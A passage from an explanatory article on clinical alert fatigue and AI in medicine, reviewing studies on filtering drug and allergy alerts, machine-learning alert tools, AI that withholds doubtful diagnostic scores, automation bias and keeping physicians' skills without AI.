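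One of those two combinations was citalopram, an antidepressant, with other drugs that lengthen the QTc interval. A rule that removes all 849 alerts about a combination has the same effect as switching the warning off, at least for those three months. The rule may be correct, but nobody checked whether any of the 849 patients had come to harm.

Wasylewicz, van de Burgt and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualized Drug–Drug Interaction Management Improves Clinical Utility*, tested this kind of filter in a hospital. Pharmacy staff first worked with basic interaction alerts while the new rules ran silently in the background, then worked with the new rules while the basic alerts ran silently.

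| Per 1,000 medication orders | Basic alerts | Alerts filtered by context |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown to pharmacy staff | 57 | 9.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.8% | 41.4% |
| Interventions by pharmacy staff | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Minutes spent on interactions | 37.2 | 13.7 |

While the new rules ran silently, they missed no important interactions. But the positive predictive values match the number of interventions, so an interaction apparently counted as important only if pharmacy staff acted on it. If staff overlooked a real problem among the 57 alerts, the filter could have removed that alert without anyone recording a miss. The rise in interventions suggests that staff had been overlooking some problems, or that the new rules also identified problems the old ones did not, so the filter did more than reduce the number of alerts.

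Adding information to alerts without removing any has worked less well. In a randomised trial by Duke and colleagues, which Chou and colleagues summarise, prescribers followed drug interaction alerts no more often when the alerts displayed the patient's latest laboratory values, such as potassium. This may be because physicians who dismiss an alert without reading it don't see those values.

### Allergies to drugs the patient has since tolerated

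Allergy alerts are good candidates for filtering because the patient's history can contradict them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and most of the rest concerned a related one, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.

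In 70% of the allergy alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts, although they have not tested this. The lower figure is the better target because it includes only patients who received the drug after someone recorded the allergy. An earlier dose might have caused the reaction.

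The study checked only whether staff had given the drug, so a patient who developed a rash afterwards would still count as having tolerated it. A more cautious filter would also check for signs of a reaction, such as a new allergy entry or an emergency dose of adrenaline.

Physicians do not seem to have made this distinction themselves. They overrode 98.9% of alerts about drugs the patient had received before and 98.8% of the others. They even overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often anticipate these alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them. Suppression would spare them tens of thousands of interruptions a year, but about 30,000 alerts would remain, and physicians have been overriding nearly all of those too.

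A more lasting remedy is to correct the allergy record. In the propranolol example, the physician knew that the asthma entry was out of date, but her click left it in place, so the next prescriber would get the same alert. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, discusses software that could suggest downgrading a recorded penicillin allergy after the patient has taken amoxicillin without trouble. Hospitals would have to decide who may approve the change, because wrongly deleting an entry would stop every later warning based on it.

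### Do quieter alerts work?

Passive alerts save physicians a click but are easier to miss. In a cluster-randomised trial by Beeler and colleagues, described by Chou and colleagues, passive potassium warnings tailored to each patient had a negligible effect on how physicians managed the risk. The warnings may have been well tailored, but physicians may not have looked at them.

Quieter alerts also make alert counts misleading. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a health system that moved an alert to the Storyboard, a panel beside the patient's chart. Logged alerts rose from 12,872 to 42,527 a week, but clinicians clicked through to the recommended activity just as often per patient as before. By the usual measure, the alert burden had more than tripled, although a line of text in a side panel may have bothered clinicians less than the old alert did.

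Better design can help when an alert recommends something useful. A randomised trial, *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, compared a commercial alert recommending a beta-blocker with one redesigned for the clinicians who would use it. Clinicians engaged with (did not dismiss outright) 62% of the redesigned alerts and 28% of the commercial ones. They prescribed the drug after 15 of 106 redesigned alerts and none of the 59 commercial ones. These numbers are small, and the redesigned alert also selected patients differently and reached more of them, so the trial did not test the effect of the screen alone.

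### Reviewing and retiring alerts

Someone has to maintain all of these filters. In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee turned this work into a competition called Clickbusters. Volunteer physicians, nurses and pharmacists reviewed each alert in ten steps, starting with its logic and how often colleagues disregarded it, and won points and prizes for their effect on the system. The center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) reports that they reviewed 84 alerts, a fifth of the total, over two three-month rounds. They switched off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged.

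The hospital's weekly alerts fell by 71,227, or about 15%. The announcement describes all of these as interruptive, but only about 43,000 of the roughly 488,000 weekly alerts had been interruptive beforehand. At least 28,000 of the removed alerts must therefore have been passive, so physicians would have noticed less of a change than the total suggests. The programme measured how often alerts appeared, not whether any patient went without a useful warning.

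Most hospitals find it easier to refuse a new alert than to retire an old one. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study from October 2026, found that the people responsible for alerts at one health system knew it had too many. But they counted an alert as successful if it appeared when it was programmed to and gave accurate information, regardless of its effect on clinicians or patients, so an alert could count as successful even if every physician ignored it.

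Some alerts appear because of a malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt about hospital admissions that appeared by accident when a physician at an outpatient clinic opened the patient's record. Staff who see such an alert are well placed to report it. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* recommends giving them a way to do so and telling them what happened to their report.

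### Can machine learning choose which alerts to show?

Machine learning can help reviewers find alert rules worth changing. *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2024) describes software that learned when users rejected alerts and suggested exceptions, such as not recommending breast cancer screening for hospice patients. Of its 1,727 suggestions, 96 matched changes that staff later made themselves or that clinicians considered good practice, and these would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. A reviewer would have to read about 18 suggestions to find one of these, which is tolerable when each can remove thousands of alerts.

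Letting software automatically hide the alerts that physicians usually dismiss is riskier. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, lists filters that learn individual prescribers' habits among the remedies that single-site studies have found feasible. Such a filter treats an override as a sign that the alert was useless. In the hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied, reviewers judged only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-function alerts appropriate. A filter trained on those overrides would have learned to hide warnings that physicians should have followed. Training the filter on expert chart reviews avoids this problem, but such reviews are expensive.

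Other products use machine learning to produce their own alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested MedGuard, which looks for drugs that don't match the patient's recorded diagnoses. It produced alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and physicians accepted 56.55% of these alerts. That is far above the usual rate for drug alerts, but a physician could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which doesn't make the prescription safer. The study also had no comparison group.

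MedAware, a commercial system, flags prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, and these alerts led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. If that means eight times as many changes *per alert*, the total number of changes fell by about 92%. That would be fine if the lost changes had been unnecessary, but otherwise the hospital gave up many useful warnings.

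The same source describes a study at two Boston medical centres, where the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. The two approaches evidently find different problems, so a hospital that replaced its rules with MedAware could lose some warnings while gaining others. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a scoping review, found ten studies of AI-refined alerts in hospitals, only two of which had put the alerts into practice.

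### What happens when an AI withholds its advice?

Diagnostic AI can use selective prediction, which withholds advice that is likely to mislead and prompts the physician to decide alone. Developers have usually tested this in simulations that assume physicians will then decide as they would without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2026). Each clinician read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. For each case, they decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

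The clinicians worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each condition, and half of these cases included at least one misleading score. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every score or a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the misleading ones. The results below concern only the conditions with misleading scores.

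| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment. But clinicians still missed patients who needed treatment as often as when the AI was wrong, and considerably more often than without AI. Missing pneumonia can be worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics, so the overall gain in accuracy may not have made patients safer.

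A real product would probably do worse, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could withhold every wrong score while withholding only a few right ones. Working software has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong, usually from how uncertain they are, and it will sometimes assign high confidence to a wrong one.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the missed treatments. But tiredness would probably have increased unneeded treatment too, and that barely changed when the scores were withheld.

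Jabbour and colleagues think some clinicians may have taken a withheld score to mean that the condition was absent, even though clinicians had to confirm before starting that the AI might or might not suspect a condition whose score was withheld. The scores that were shown may also have drawn attention away from the conditions without scores. If the screen shows that heart failure is likely and gives no score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily and seems a sufficient explanation.

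Ordinary alerts encourage the same habit, because no alert usually means no problem. With selective prediction, silence means only that the software could not make a reliable prediction. Clinicians who had used decision support before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, while the others missed 13 points more. The experienced users may have learned what silence means, but they were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these influences.

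A hospital could withhold all of a patient's scores if any of them is doubtful, so that no remaining score distracts the physician. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the AI's input or none, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong advice. Hospitals that filter drug alerts should expect a related problem, because a physician who believes that the filter keeps every important warning may stop checking for the 5% that it removes.

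### Judgement before advice, and explanations

Physicians can also record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This should make them less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion without noticing, and it gives them practice diagnosing without help. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed worked this way, but many still dismissed or accepted the AI's result with little thought.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their opinion first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first. If the difference is real, it may be because the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and those who had already committed to an answer were slower to change it. Judging first is most useful when the AI is wrong, so a fair test would include deliberate errors in the AI's advice and measure the physicians' unaided skill some months later.

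Asking physicians for their judgement before they see the software's output also doesn't suit every tool. Drug-interaction alerts already appear after the physician has chosen a drug. Endoscopists can't give their judgement first, because the software marks polyps on live video. The method works best for X-rays, mammograms and written diagnoses, where its main drawback is the time it takes.

Explanations seem to give physicians little protection against wrong predictions. In an earlier experiment on respiratory failure by Jabbour and several of the same colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023), deliberately biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the software also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its prediction, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Highlighting shows which parts of the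 image affected the prediction, but a clinician still has to work out whether the prediction is right. The traffic-light ratings in the trial of behavioural nudges helped more, perhaps because they showed physicians which advice to doubt.

### Practising without the algorithm

Aviation is the usual model for scheduled work without AI. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026), an opinion article, points out that pilots keep practising manual landings although airliners rely heavily on automation. The analogy supports practice in general but doesn't show how much or what kind a physician needs. Since automation weakened pilots' ability to diagnose failures more than their manual flying, physicians may need to practise noticing the software's mistakes as well as working without it.

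The only medical evidence on AI-free sessions is indirect, and it conflicts. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If that was deskilling, regular work without AI did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also alternated between rooms with and without the software, and the stronger ones improved. Neither study had a comparison group that always used AI, which a test of scheduled practice would need.

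Such sessions also put patients at greater risk of a missed adenoma. In the US veterans' study, the devices raised the adenoma detection rate by 4.9 percentage points, so a hospital that switched them off for one colonoscopy in ten would find adenomas in about five fewer patients per 1,000. Recorded cases avoid this risk, but watching a video doesn't exercise the skill of steering the camera.

Hospitals could also audit how physicians perform without AI, but one physician's results are too noisy to show a modest decline. If an endoscopist finds adenomas in 30% of patients, chance alone could put her rate anywhere from about 21% to 39% in 100 AI-free colonoscopies. Narrowing that range to 27% to 33% would take about 900 colonoscopies. Standard test cases with known answers are more efficient. Readers in the NHS breast screening programme already assess such sets of mammograms in a scheme called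 PERFORMS, and a hospital could use similar sets to compare readers' performance with and without AI. An audit would detect a loss of skill, but physicians would still need practice to reverse it.

Feedback on past overrides would show physicians what happened next. They seldom learn this, which is one of the main reasons they judge alerts badly. At the teaching hospital with 38,409 very severe alerts, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those. Physicians accepted 79.2% of the recommendations, so they were evidently willing to reconsider when a colleague raised the problem. However, the pharmacists were correcting current orders, and the study did not measure whether the physicians' later overrides improved. A monthly summary of each physician's overrides, including the justified ones and what happened to the patients, remains a proposal.

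### Should trainees start without AI?

Some hospitals have begun to set rules for using AI. DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule* reports that staff at the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York must be able to perform a task themselves before they use AI for it. Dyrda's (2026) *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* reports that Banner Health, another US health system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees get it. Neither policy comes with evidence that it preserves skill.

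The colonoscopy research gives such rules some indirect support. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists, who had learned the basics before they got AI, were no worse after losing it. Trainees can need several hundred procedures to find adenomas reliably, so a rule based on demonstrated skill makes more sense than a fixed number of months. Until then, a supervisor could watch the AI's marks on a separate screen and speak up only if the trainee missed a polyp, so patients would still have the software's help.

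Hospitals also have to decide which skills are worth this effort. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports on a conference where the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. A framework from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society similarly states that the objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", as quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

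The same article describes a more radical view from *JAMA*, that AI alone will probably outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI at the cognitive parts of medicine. Two of the *JAMA* authors run a health AI company and a venture capital firm, so they have an interest in the prediction, but several of the language model trials give it some support. If they are right, it will become less worthwhile for physicians to practise diagnosis so that they can overrule the AI.

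Practising for AI outages would still make sense. HFMA, an association for hospital finance managers, proposes that hospitals prepare to work without AI much as they keep generators for power cuts. For that purpose, a hospital needs enough people on each shift who can diagnose, prescribe and read urgent scans safely until the AI is back, but not every physician needs to match the software.
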